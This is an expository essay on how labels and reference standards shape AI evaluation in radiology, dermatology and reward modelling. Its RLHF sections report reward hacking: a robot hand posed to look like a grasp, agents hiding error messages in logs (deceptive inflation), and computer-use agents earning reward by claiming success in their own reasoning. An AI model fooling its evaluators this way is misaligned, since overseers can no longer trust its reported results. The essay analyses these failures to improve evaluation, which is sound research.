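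In *Assessment of radiologist performance in the detection of lung nodules* (2009), Armato and colleagues measured how much the choice of panel matters. Four thoracic radiologists independently marked nodules of at least 3 mm on 25 scans. The researchers then built several versions of the "truth" from the marks of two or three of them, and scored the remaining radiologists against each version. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89. The radiologists' average sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%, and their false positives from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan. Two projects could train on the same 25 scans with one counting almost six times as many nodules as the other. Without pathology, neither could tell whether the extra nodules were real.

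Few studies have outside evidence to compare with their labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 AI studies of this disease, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the model received, and one more did not disclose enough to establish where its labels came from. Only six had an independent reference suited to detecting the disease when the image was taken. The review was not systematic, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

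Much of the problem in this case is the image itself. In one study of human cadavers that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, a single digital dental radiograph showed 27% of the disease that tissue sections confirmed, while a three-dimensional dental scan showed 89%. If a lesion leaves no mark on the radiograph, the model and the reader will both miss it, even when the reader can't see the model's output and so can't copy it.

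Alkhattab and Bokhary also compare two evaluations of the same family of commercial dental software. The software's sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same radiographs, but 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read without seeing its results. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth and the two evaluations differed in other ways, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

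What would a high score against such labels mean if the model simply reproduced what readers do? Alkhattab and Bokhary work this out as

$$Se_{\text{true}} = Se_{\text{AI}} \cdot Se_{H} + (1 - Sp_{\text{AI}})(1 - Se_{H})$$

where $Se_{\text{AI}}$ and $Sp_{\text{AI}}$ are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the readers' labels and $Se_H$ is the readers' own sensitivity to the disease. The first term covers disease that the readers found and the model reports too. The second covers disease that they missed, which the model is assumed to flag only as often as it raises false alarms. A reported sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.98 then becomes 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.26, if the readers find 27% of the disease.

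They call this a scenario and warn against using it as a correction, and the lung study supports this warning. Given the detector's scores against the majority vote, the formula predicts a true sensitivity of about 70%, but the actual sensitivity was 82.6%. The detector found more than half of the cancers that the majority missed, so it shared only some of the experts' errors. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the reported sensitivity would, if anything, have been too low, because some of the experts' false alarms would have counted as cancers that the detector missed. The readers' labels alone are not enough to determine how much the errors overlap.

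### Inferring the truth from the readings

Latent class analysis tries to infer the true state of each image without outside evidence. It treats that state as a hidden class, such as "lesion" or "no lesion", and assumes that each reader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. A well-known version, the Dawid-Skene model, also allows more than two classes. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published it in 1979 for combining clinicians' differing assessments of the same patients.

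Let $\pi$ be the share of images with a lesion, and let $s_j$ and $c_j$ be the sensitivity and specificity of reader $j$. If $x_j$ is 1 when that reader reports a lesion and 0 otherwise, the probability of a particular set of answers is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \pi \prod_{j} s_j^{x_j}(1-s_j)^{1-x_j} + (1-\pi) \prod_{j} (1-c_j)^{x_j} c_j^{1-x_j}$$

Nobody knows the true classes or the readers' error rates at the start, so the usual fitting method alternates between estimating one and the other. It begins with provisional labels, often from a majority vote, and estimates each reader's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of a lesion in each image, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

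The result can overrule a majority. Suppose 10% of images show a lesion. Reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. If A reports a lesion and the other two do not, the majority says "absent". The lesion's share of the total probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.61$$

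so the model leans towards "present", because B and C often miss lesions and A seldom raises a false alarm.

In the Korean study, latent class analysis came closer to the clinical gold standard than the other four expert standards did, with a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 100%. Huh and colleagues attribute this to its use of all ten experts' individual tendencies. The method detected about two more of the 50 cancers than the majority vote did, but still missed about 14.

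Its weakness lies in the multiplication of the readers' probabilities. This is valid only if, once the true class is fixed, one reader's mistake says nothing about whether another reader makes it too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show a lesion, that three readers each miss 30% of the lesions, and that nobody raises a false alarm. If they miss lesions independently, the chance that a majority misses one is

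$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If all three miss the same lesions, the majority misses 30%.

| Readers who report the lesion | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 34 | 70 |
| **Two** | 44 | 0 |
| **One** | 19 | 0 |
| **None** | 3 | 30 |

When the readers miss lesions independently, the many split votes let the model estimate that each reader misses about 30% of lesions and that about three lesions were missed by all three readers. When the readers all miss the same lesions, there are no split votes, and the model fits the data perfectly by estimating that 70 images show a lesion and that every reader is always right. Cohen's kappa is 1 for the readers with identical misses and about 0.68 for any two of the independent readers, even though the independent readers supply the better labels.

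Real panels fall somewhere in between. Huh and colleagues compared majority votes from panels of different sizes and found an average sensitivity of 65.3% with three experts and 68.0% with nine. If equally skilled experts had missed cancers independently, a sensitivity of 65.3% with three would imply that each expert found about 60% of cancers, and panels of nine would have found about 74%. The actual gain was only about a third of that, as one would expect if some cancers were hard for everyone.

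The model may fit the data well even when readers share errors. Three readers who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates per reader, so it can fit almost any data from three readers. With more readers, statisticians can test for some kinds of shared error and model them, but a lesion that every reader misses still produces the same answers as a healthy lung.

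### A robot hand in front of the camera

Training a policy on human judgements makes it more likely to do whatever annotators mistake for success, whereas a cancer's position in the lung does not depend on what radiologists tend to overlook.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of video clips. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The team fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the policy to score higher on that model, while annotators kept comparing new clips.

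OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model measured what made people prefer one clip to another, not whether the hand touched the object, so holding the hand in the right place relative to the camera could receive as high a reward as grasping the object.

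Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error. Their reward model assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which changes the predicted probability of preferring clip $A$ to

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + 0.05$$

where $r$ is the total score of a clip. The formula never predicts a preference with more than 95% confidence, so a stray click cannot pull the scores very far. It suits slips of attention, which fall on either clip and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. The illusion created by the camera always favours the hovering hand. A hundred annotators watching through the same camera would probably make the same choice, and their agreement would only make the reward model more confident in it.

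Choosing which clips to show may not help much either. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models together and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. If all the models have learned from the same mistake about hovering, their predictions about it will tend to agree, so the method is unlikely to select those pairs again.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The announcement doesn't report how often the failure occurred or how many annotators it fooled, so it shows only that training can produce such behaviour.

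### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical account of what happens when annotators see only part of the situation. Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in one run of the policy, and $G(s)$ for how good the run really is. The annotator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video from one angle, and forms a belief $B$ about which runs could have produced it. The run's apparent value is the average of $G$ under that belief:

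$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

The annotator compares runs by their apparent values. Standard training assumes that the annotator saw everything, so the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, even with unlimited comparisons.

Suppose a real grasp has a value of 1 and any other outcome has a value of 0. When the hand covers the object, annotators think there is an 80% chance that the robot has grasped it. One policy grasps the object 60% of the time, with the hand covering it, and visibly drops it the rest of the time. Its true average value is 0.60, but its apparent average value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second policy always hovers in front of the object without grasping it. Its true value is 0, but its apparent value is 0.80, so training favours hovering.

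Lang and colleagues separate the annotator's errors into overestimation, $E^{+} = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and underestimation, $E^{-} = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaged over a policy's runs, these give

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

where $J$ is the policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one. Now compare a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. This is possible only if it has more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

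They call the first possibility "deceptive inflation", in which the policy looks better partly because annotators overestimate it more. The hovering hand is an example. The second is "overjustification", in which a policy gives up real value in a way that makes annotators underestimate it less. By the main theorem, at least one of the two must occur whenever training on partial views leads to a policy of the first kind. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

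Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the annotator reads only a log. In one, the agent can discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. If the annotator thinks a missing entry probably means the agent never attempted the step, training favours hiding the errors. In the other, a successful installation logs nothing by default, and a suspicious annotator assumes the agent skipped the step. Training then favours producing a long, unwanted log that proves the work was done. In experiments with simulated annotators, the trained behaviour switched at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

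The proof assumes a single annotator with fixed values, whose choices follow the logistic formula, and requires that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes that the policy sees the whole situation and that the annotator doesn't know which policy produced the run. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not be fooled on average, even without watching anything. Lang and colleagues regard their model of human choice as optimistic and expect real annotators to cause problems at least as bad. Their examples are very small and do not show how often deceptive inflation happens in practice.

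One remedy is to include the annotator's beliefs in the reward model, so that training recovers $G$ from judgements of $G_{\text{obs}}$. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests, all of which standard training had failed. But it requires knowing what annotators believe when they see each observation, and those beliefs may differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only annotators' expectations about features that matter to the reward, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They also prove that a small mistake about the beliefs causes only a small error in the reward, provided that the judgements contain enough information to determine the reward.

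Sometimes annotators' choices don't reveal their values. In the grasping example, annotators who see the covered object give a grasp a weight of 0.8 and hovering a weight of 0.2. Raising the value of hovering by 1 and lowering the value of a grasp by 0.25 changes the apparent value by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. If no other view distinguishes the two sets of values, annotators with either set would make the same choices. A learning system could not determine which set is right from any amount of such feedback, even if it knew the annotators' beliefs perfectly. The example with hidden error messages has this kind of ambiguity, and it includes the one test in which modelling the annotators' beliefs did not help.

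Other remedies give annotators more information. Developers could combine many cheap judgements from partial views with a few expensive ones from full views, or let annotators question the policy about what it has observed. The second option is less dependable than OpenAI's white lines, because getting truthful answers from the policy is an unsolved problem.

### Judging replayed recordings of computer use

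AI agents that operate a computer pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone has to judge whether an agent completed its task, usually from a recording of screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. Developers increasingly use AI models' judgements as a training reward, and *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the models make them.

The team first needed reliable human labels. Six annotators tried out the computer environments before labelling any recordings. Three of them independently replayed each recording step by step, chose "success" or "fail" and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 recordings, with an alpha of 0.797. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together, and the team discarded 109 recordings with quality problems, which left 1,019.

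The team accepted unanimous verdicts as final, so this procedure could not catch an error that all three annotators made. A further review of 373 difficult candidates corrected 18 labels. Annotators had split on only 282 recordings in all, so at least 91 of those candidates must have had unanimous verdicts at first, but the review left out most recordings with unanimous verdicts.

Failed runs can look convincingly like successes. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the result was zero, which contradicted the data on the screen. A full replay gives annotators a chance to notice this. But it shows only what the screenshots captured, so every annotator could miss a mistake inside a file that the agent never reopened.

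Sun and colleagues then tested 27 models as judges, giving each the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The best model, Claude-Opus-4-8, matched the human label on 89.7% of recordings. Across all the judges, accepting a failed run was about three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%, so the judges evidently relied heavily on the agent's own account. An agent that writes part of the record can earn a reward by claiming success. Lang and colleagues' analysis excluded this possibility by assuming that the agent cannot directly influence what the annotator observes.

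A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the three tended to fail on the same recordings. If their errors were independent, three judges that were each right 89.5% of the time would reach about 97%. For 99% of the recordings, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote does not identify which one.

Despite this, Sun and colleagues used agreement between judges to label their training data, keeping a recording only when several strong models gave nearly unanimous verdicts. This removed many doubtful labels but could not remove mistakes that the models shared. They then trained a smaller judge in two stages. The second stage focused on failed runs that looked successful, and rewarded the judge for matching the agreed label. On the hardest human-labelled recordings, training raised the share of failures the judge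 caught from 14.1% to 57.6%, so it had not simply copied the labelling models' tendency to accept failed runs. However, the share of successful runs it recognised fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

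## Scoring models on images where experts split

Developers often compare a model with specialists by counting how often each matches a panel's majority label. When the panel has voted three to two, a careful specialist from outside it will often agree with the minority, which counts as an error. A weak model also makes errors on such images, so the specialist and the model can end up with similar scores. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, worked out how large this effect should be and tested it on chest radiographs.

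The study used the test set of CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently labelled the test set's 500 radiographs for nine findings, and their majority vote was the reference standard. Three other radiologists had read the same images, so the study could score both these radiologists and four general-purpose models against that standard: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. Newer models have since overtaken these four, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the choice of models.

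### Labelling as a coin toss

If four of the five radiologists chose a label, Elangovan and colleagues assume that another radiologist has a chance $p$ of 4/5 of choosing it too. Labelling $N$ such images is like tossing a biased coin $N$ times, so the expected accuracy is $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At $p = 0.6$, a radiologist has almost no chance of matching the majority on 80 or more of 100 images (about 1.6 in 100,000). At $p = 0.9$, the chance is 99%. With only ten images, the chance of matching the majority on at least 80% of them is 17% even at $p = 0.6$.

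For rare findings, researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy, because F1 gives no credit for correct negatives. It combines recall, which is another name for sensitivity, with precision, the share of a reader's "present" labels that are correct. In terms of counts,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of positives found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Let $m$ be the share of images that the majority labelled positive. A reader who matches the majority with probability $p$ finds $mNp$ of the positives, misses $mN(1-p)$ and raises $(1-m)N(1-p)$ false alarms. The misses and false alarms add up to $N(1-p)$, so the expected score is

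$$F1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

In a set of 100 images, ten of them positive, a reader with $p = 0.9$ finds nine of the ten positives but also raises nine false alarms among the 90 negatives, which gives an F1 of 18/(18 + 10), or about 0.64. The same reader would score 0.90 if half of the images were positive. A low F1 can therefore come from divided experts, a rare finding or both, even when the reader is as good as the panel.

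### Results by level of agreement

When the panel was unanimous, the three other radiologists matched its label on about 95% of images, averaged over the findings. When the panel had split three to two, they matched it on 63%, close to the predicted 60%. (For unanimous images the team set $p$ to 0.97, since a value of 1 would predict perfect scores.)

The gap between the models and the radiologists also depended on how the experts split. Averaged over the nine findings, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.23 below the radiologists' on unanimous images and only 0.02 below on three-to-two splits. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 0.19 and 0.02. Gemini 3's results on two findings show how this affects a pooled score. "Support devices" are tubes, pacemakers and similar hardware.

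| Finding and panel vote | Images | Positive | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiomegaly, 3–2** | 142 | 51% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **Cardiomegaly, 4–1** | 196 | 37% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| **Cardiomegaly, 5–0** | 162 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| **Cardiomegaly, all** | 500 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
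| **Support devices, 3–2** | 50 | 58% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| **Support devices, 4–1** | 105 | 71% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| **Support devices, 5–0** | 345 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| **Support devices, all** | 500 | 52% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

On all 500 images, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 for recognising an enlarged heart, against 0.68 for a radiologist. At least one panel member had dissented on about 145 of the 151 positive images, and F1 ignores correct negatives, so this apparent near-parity is based almost entirely on contested images. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that contested images also explain earlier reports of expert-level performance on CheXpert, in which a model scored 0.60 and radiologists 0.62.

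Pooled accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose specialists match the majority on 97% of unanimous images and 60% of split ones, while a weak model matches it on 80% and 60%. If 90% of the test images are unanimous, the pooled scores are 93% for the specialists and 78% for the model. If only 20% are unanimous, the scores are 67% and 64%, and with 500 images that gap could easily be due to chance. The support devices resemble the first case, since the panel was unanimous on 345 of the 500 images, and the pooled scores show the model's weakness clearly.

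Two models can rank differently on images where experts split than on images where they agree. For cardiomegaly, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher F1 than Gemini 3 on the split images (0.69 against 0.67) but a lower F1 on the unanimous images (0.13 against 0.35).

### Limits of the coin-toss argument

The cardiomegaly gap on unanimous images is less certain than it appears, because only six of those 162 images were positive. The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 found about four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms. Its accuracy was seven points below the radiologists', only slightly more than the six-point gap on all 500 images. The weakness was therefore already visible in accuracy across all 500 images, though not in F1.

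F1 also overstates how well the models did on split images. A model that ignores the image and always answers "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $m$, so its F1 is $2m/(1+m)$. This is 0.67 for the split cardiomegaly images and 0.73 for the split support-device images, at least as high as the radiologists' scores and about the same as Gemini 3's.

The accuracy results are more mixed. Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by an average of ten points on unanimous images and three on split ones, which is consistent with the argument. GPT-5.1 trailed by about 12 points in both groups. On split images for consolidation, its accuracy was 35%, well below chance, while the radiologists reached 66%. A model that reports a finding far too often will still do badly on images where experts disagree, so scores on these images provide some information about the model.

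The value $p$ describes someone who votes like another member of the panel. A model trained on the same five radiologists' labels could exceed $p$ by learning their habits and matching their majority more often than a sixth radiologist would.

Five votes also give only a rough estimate of $p$. Suppose 80% of all radiologists would call a particular heart enlarged. Five chosen at random will be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time, so the same image could land in either group. After a three-to-two split, a sixth radiologist will match the majority with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. For an image that divides the whole profession evenly, this probability is 0.5, although the majority's recorded vote share is 0.6 in both cases. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that more votes bring the estimate closer to the real figure, but they treat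 five as enough in their analysis.

They also treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have ruled differently. The opposite verdicts of Duggan's two panels on one pneumothorax suggest that this is reasonable when the adjudicator sees only what the panel saw. It fails if the adjudicator has a CT scan or a biopsy result, or if discussion makes people notice something they had overlooked, as with the fractures in Duggan's study. If two of five radiologists see such a fracture, the majority label is "absent", $p$ is 0.6, and a model that finds the fracture loses a point, although all five radiologists might answer "present" after a second look. Elangovan and colleagues limit their argument to labels that rest on majority opinion and set $p$ to 1 for objective answers, but whether a radiograph shows a fracture is an objective question, and a dataset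 may hold only opinions about it.

Their mammogram data add less evidence than their size suggests. About 200,000 examinations had readings from two doctors, with a third label to settle disagreements, but none had a reading from an independent doctor. The team simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that had formed the reference, which guarantees the simulated doctor a perfect score wherever the two doctors agreed. The AI system's accuracy was 25 points below the simulated doctor's on the disputed images and 42 points below on the rest.

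Images that people find hard can sometimes reveal large differences in accuracy between people and models. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Where they gave a 1, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the algorithm. Where they gave a 5, theirs was 0.90 and the algorithm's was 0.82. Low confidence is different from a divided reference standard, though, because a lesion can be hard to judge by eye even when a biopsy would give a clear answer. The coin-toss argument applies to cases where the label comes from divided opinion.

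Outside radiology, the gap between a model and experts can narrow on images where the reference experts disagree. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) compared a purpose-built skin classifier with Stanford dermatologists, using a separate panel of three dermatologists as the reference. The score was the share of cases in which the first three diagnoses included the panel's leading one. For photographs taken in clinics, the classifier scored 82% and the Stanford dermatologists 92% when the panel was unanimous. When two of the three panelists agreed, both scored 75%, and when none agreed, the classifier scored 63% and the Stanford dermatologists 62%. On patients' own photographs, the gap narrowed but did not close.

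### Many possible labels for one skin lesion

A dermatologist who is unsure usually gives a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what the photograph shows. Uncertainty then appears both within each dermatologist's list and in the differences between lists. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues used both kinds of uncertainty to score classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. Their data came from *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which had scored its classifier mainly against the diagnosis chosen by a vote of the panel of dermatologists.

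The usual vote gives the first condition on each list a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Each condition's share is its summed weight across the lists divided by the total weight, and the condition with the largest share becomes the label. In one case, six dermatologists looked at a lesion that might have been a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two ranked haemangioma alone in first place, one named only melanoma, one tied both with a skin tag, and two ranked other conditions first. If tied conditions split their weight equally, haemangioma gets about 33% and melanoma about 27%. The label is then "haemangioma", and the reference standard no longer includes melanoma.

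Stutz and colleagues treat these shares as an estimate that could have come out differently. They draw 1,000 alternative sets of shares for each image, and each set has its own leading condition. One of their two methods draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1, centred on the voted shares. The other, the Plackett-Luce model, assumes that each dermatologist builds a list by picking conditions one at a time, with more plausible conditions more likely to come first. The classifier's score is the fraction of all draws in which its predictions include the leading condition:

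$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}(\lambda_i^{(t)}) \in C_k(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th of $T$ draws for image $i$, $C_k(x_i)$ is the set of the classifier's first $k$ predictions, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

For the disputed lesion, one classifier's three predictions included haemangioma but not melanoma, a cancer that five of the six dermatologists had listed. Another classifier's predictions included both. Both classifiers would be right against the single label, but the adjusted score penalises the first for omitting melanoma. The first scored 0.52 with the Dirichlet method and 0.70 with Plackett-Luce, while the second scored 0.99 and 1.

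The leading condition was uncertain for at least a quarter of the test images. Accuracy for the first three predictions varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and scoring against a single label usually gave the classifiers higher scores than their average over the draws. When Stutz and colleagues required the classifier's first two or three predictions to match those of the reference exactly, scores fell much further and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

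The spread of the draws depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. The data don't determine this setting, so the team reports results for a range of values. With complete trust, every draw is the same and the method gives the ordinary score. The method also deals mainly with doubt about which condition would come first. If a thousand dermatologists split 60 to 40, the top condition is clear, so the adjusted accuracy treats the case as settled even though 40% would choose the other condition. The stricter score partly corrects for this because it includes conditions beyond the first.

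Two dermatologists discussed the most uncertain cases with the team and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The discussions were informal, but they suggest that reviewing the same photographs again would not have settled many of the labels.

### Scores that use vote shares

For findings that are either present or absent, scoring against the votes needs no random draws. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapted the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones. If three of five annotators report a finding, the image counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. With the images sorted from the model's highest score to its lowest, the adapted measure is

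$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} q_j\,(1-q_i)}{\left(\sum_i q_i\right)\left(\sum_i (1-q_i)\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of annotators who reported the finding in image $i$.

If three images have vote shares of 1, 0.6 and 0, a majority vote makes the first two positive. A model that ranks both above the third gets an ordinary AUC of 1, whichever of the two it ranks first. Its soft AUC is 2.0/2.24, or about 0.89, if it ranks the unanimous image first, and 1.6/2.24, or about 0.71, if it ranks the disputed one first. A model therefore gets a higher soft AUC if it is more confident where the annotators were. Even the best order scores below 1, so soft scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement are hard to compare.

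Lionetti and colleagues tried this measure, and a similar version of average precision, on skin photographs and two collections of chest radiographs. Scores generally fell, and the ranking of the models often changed, sometimes including which model came first. When the team resampled the annotations, the soft measures gave more stable rankings than the ordinary ones. Most of these tests used small classifiers built on older networks, but the ranking of models from the CheXpert leaderboard also changed.

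A stable ranking can still be wrong. If all five annotators miss a nodule, its share is 0 and the soft AUC treats its absence as certain. A share of 0.4 can come from a threshold disagreement or a detection disagreement. The formula treats these alike, so the vote shares should be reported with some record of what the annotators disagreed about.

### Photographs that not everyone would grade

All these scores leave out images that annotators declined to judge. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) began with 716 cases from SCIN, a public dataset of photographs that people took of their own skin, usually with a phone. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case, but all three considered the photographs gradable in only 318, fewer than half. Dropping the other cases makes the comparison cleaner, but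 an app for the public would still receive photographs like them.

Dolphin and Knowles wanted to hold out each of three dermatologists in turn and compare that person and three AI models with the other two dermatologists. For each case, the public files combined the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list, with no record of who gave each one. Each dermatologist's diagnoses appeared in order of falling confidence, so a rise in confidence had to mark the start of the next person's. This method split the list cleanly in only 78 of the 318 cases, and these were harder than average. Storing an annotator number with each diagnosis would have made it possible to split the other 240 as well.

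The models were low- to mid-priced, so the results understate what AI could do. The loosest measure counted a success if any diagnosis matched one from either of the other two dermatologists. The held-out dermatologist succeeded 74% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 68%. The strictest measure required the first diagnosis to match the pair's leading one, and the dermatologist scored 28.6% and the model 29.1%. Dolphin and Knowles describe the model's performance as essentially equal to an individual dermatologist's, but note that this holds only on the strict measures. Because the dermatologist matched the other two less than a third of the time on the strictest measure, the similar scores are weak evidence that the model is as skilled as a dermatologist.

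Across the 318 gradable cases, the models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18). A rule that sent cases to a doctor when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many that the dermatologists found difficult.

### Testing a reward model against human labels

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher. If annotators split three to two over a pair of draft radiology reports, another annotator may side with the majority only about 60% of the time. A reward model with 70% accuracy could therefore be nearly as good as a person or much worse, depending on how many pairs annotators dispute.

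The choice of test can also determine which scoring model a developer adopts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines language models used as judges of other models' outputs, on tasks where more than one rating can be correct. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several correct ratings. These judges are not reward models trained on images, but developers select both by their agreement with people.

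A better test would have several people judge each pair independently, ideally people who did not supply the training labels, so that a reward model can't score well just by learning one panel's habits. If the developer stores each vote with its annotator's number, they can hold out each person in turn and see how well a human does on the same pairs. The best pairs for comparing two reward models are those with near-unanimous votes, provided there are enough of them with each kind of answer. The developer still needs a separate set of images with CT or pathology results to catch errors that annotators share.

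On contested pairs, the size of the score gap matters more than which answer scores higher. When five annotators split three to two, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. A reward model that scores the answers 3 points apart predicts that 95% of people would choose the higher-scoring one. An accuracy test counts either gap as correct if the majority's answer scores higher, but a policy trained with the 3-point gap would receive a much larger reward for an answer that two of the five annotators had rejected.

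## Reward models trained on divided votes

When five annotators split three to two over a pair of answers, a training file can record all five votes or only the winning answer. This choice affects how far apart the reward model scores the two answers. Even if the difference is small, policy training can then lead the policy to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

### From votes to a reward gap

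Suppose a radiograph shows a faint round shadow, and readers compare two draft reports that differ only in saying "no nodule" or "nodule". A share $q$ of the readers prefer "no nodule". Let $g$ be the reward for "no nodule" minus the reward for "nodule". The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a share $\sigma(g)$ of readers will prefer "no nodule", so the average loss over many votes is

$$L(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

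The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g) - q$. Training widens the gap while the predicted share is below the actual one and narrows it when the predicted share is above. It settles where the two are equal:

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of the vote. If 70% of readers prefer "no nodule", the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, a narrow split and a unanimous vote look identical in the data. Every pair has $q = 1$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops, developers often penalise very large scores, and the reward model has to give similar images similar scores.

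A reward model can learn how divided readers are from one vote per image, because similar images share a score. Suppose a dataset has thousands of faint shadows that the model can't tell apart, and 70% of readers would say "no nodule" for each. With one reader per image, about 70% of the labels are "no nodule" and the model learns the correct score gap of 0.85. With five readers per image and only the majority label kept, about 84% of the labels are "no nodule" and the gap rises to 1.64. The majority label may be the better guess about each patient, but training on it makes the model overstate how much readers agree.

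Even a correct reward gap describes only how the readers voted, and a CT scan might show that the 30% were right. Some readers may also have voted without a settled judgement. If 40% firmly prefer "no nodule" and the other 60% pick at random, the vote is still 70–30, and the reward model learns the same gap of 0.85. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. In about 20% of the pairs of similar prompts they checked, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They recommend repeating some items in a later session, which would also work for radiographs.

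### From a small gap to a certain answer

The policy is trained for a high average reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of each answer $y$ is

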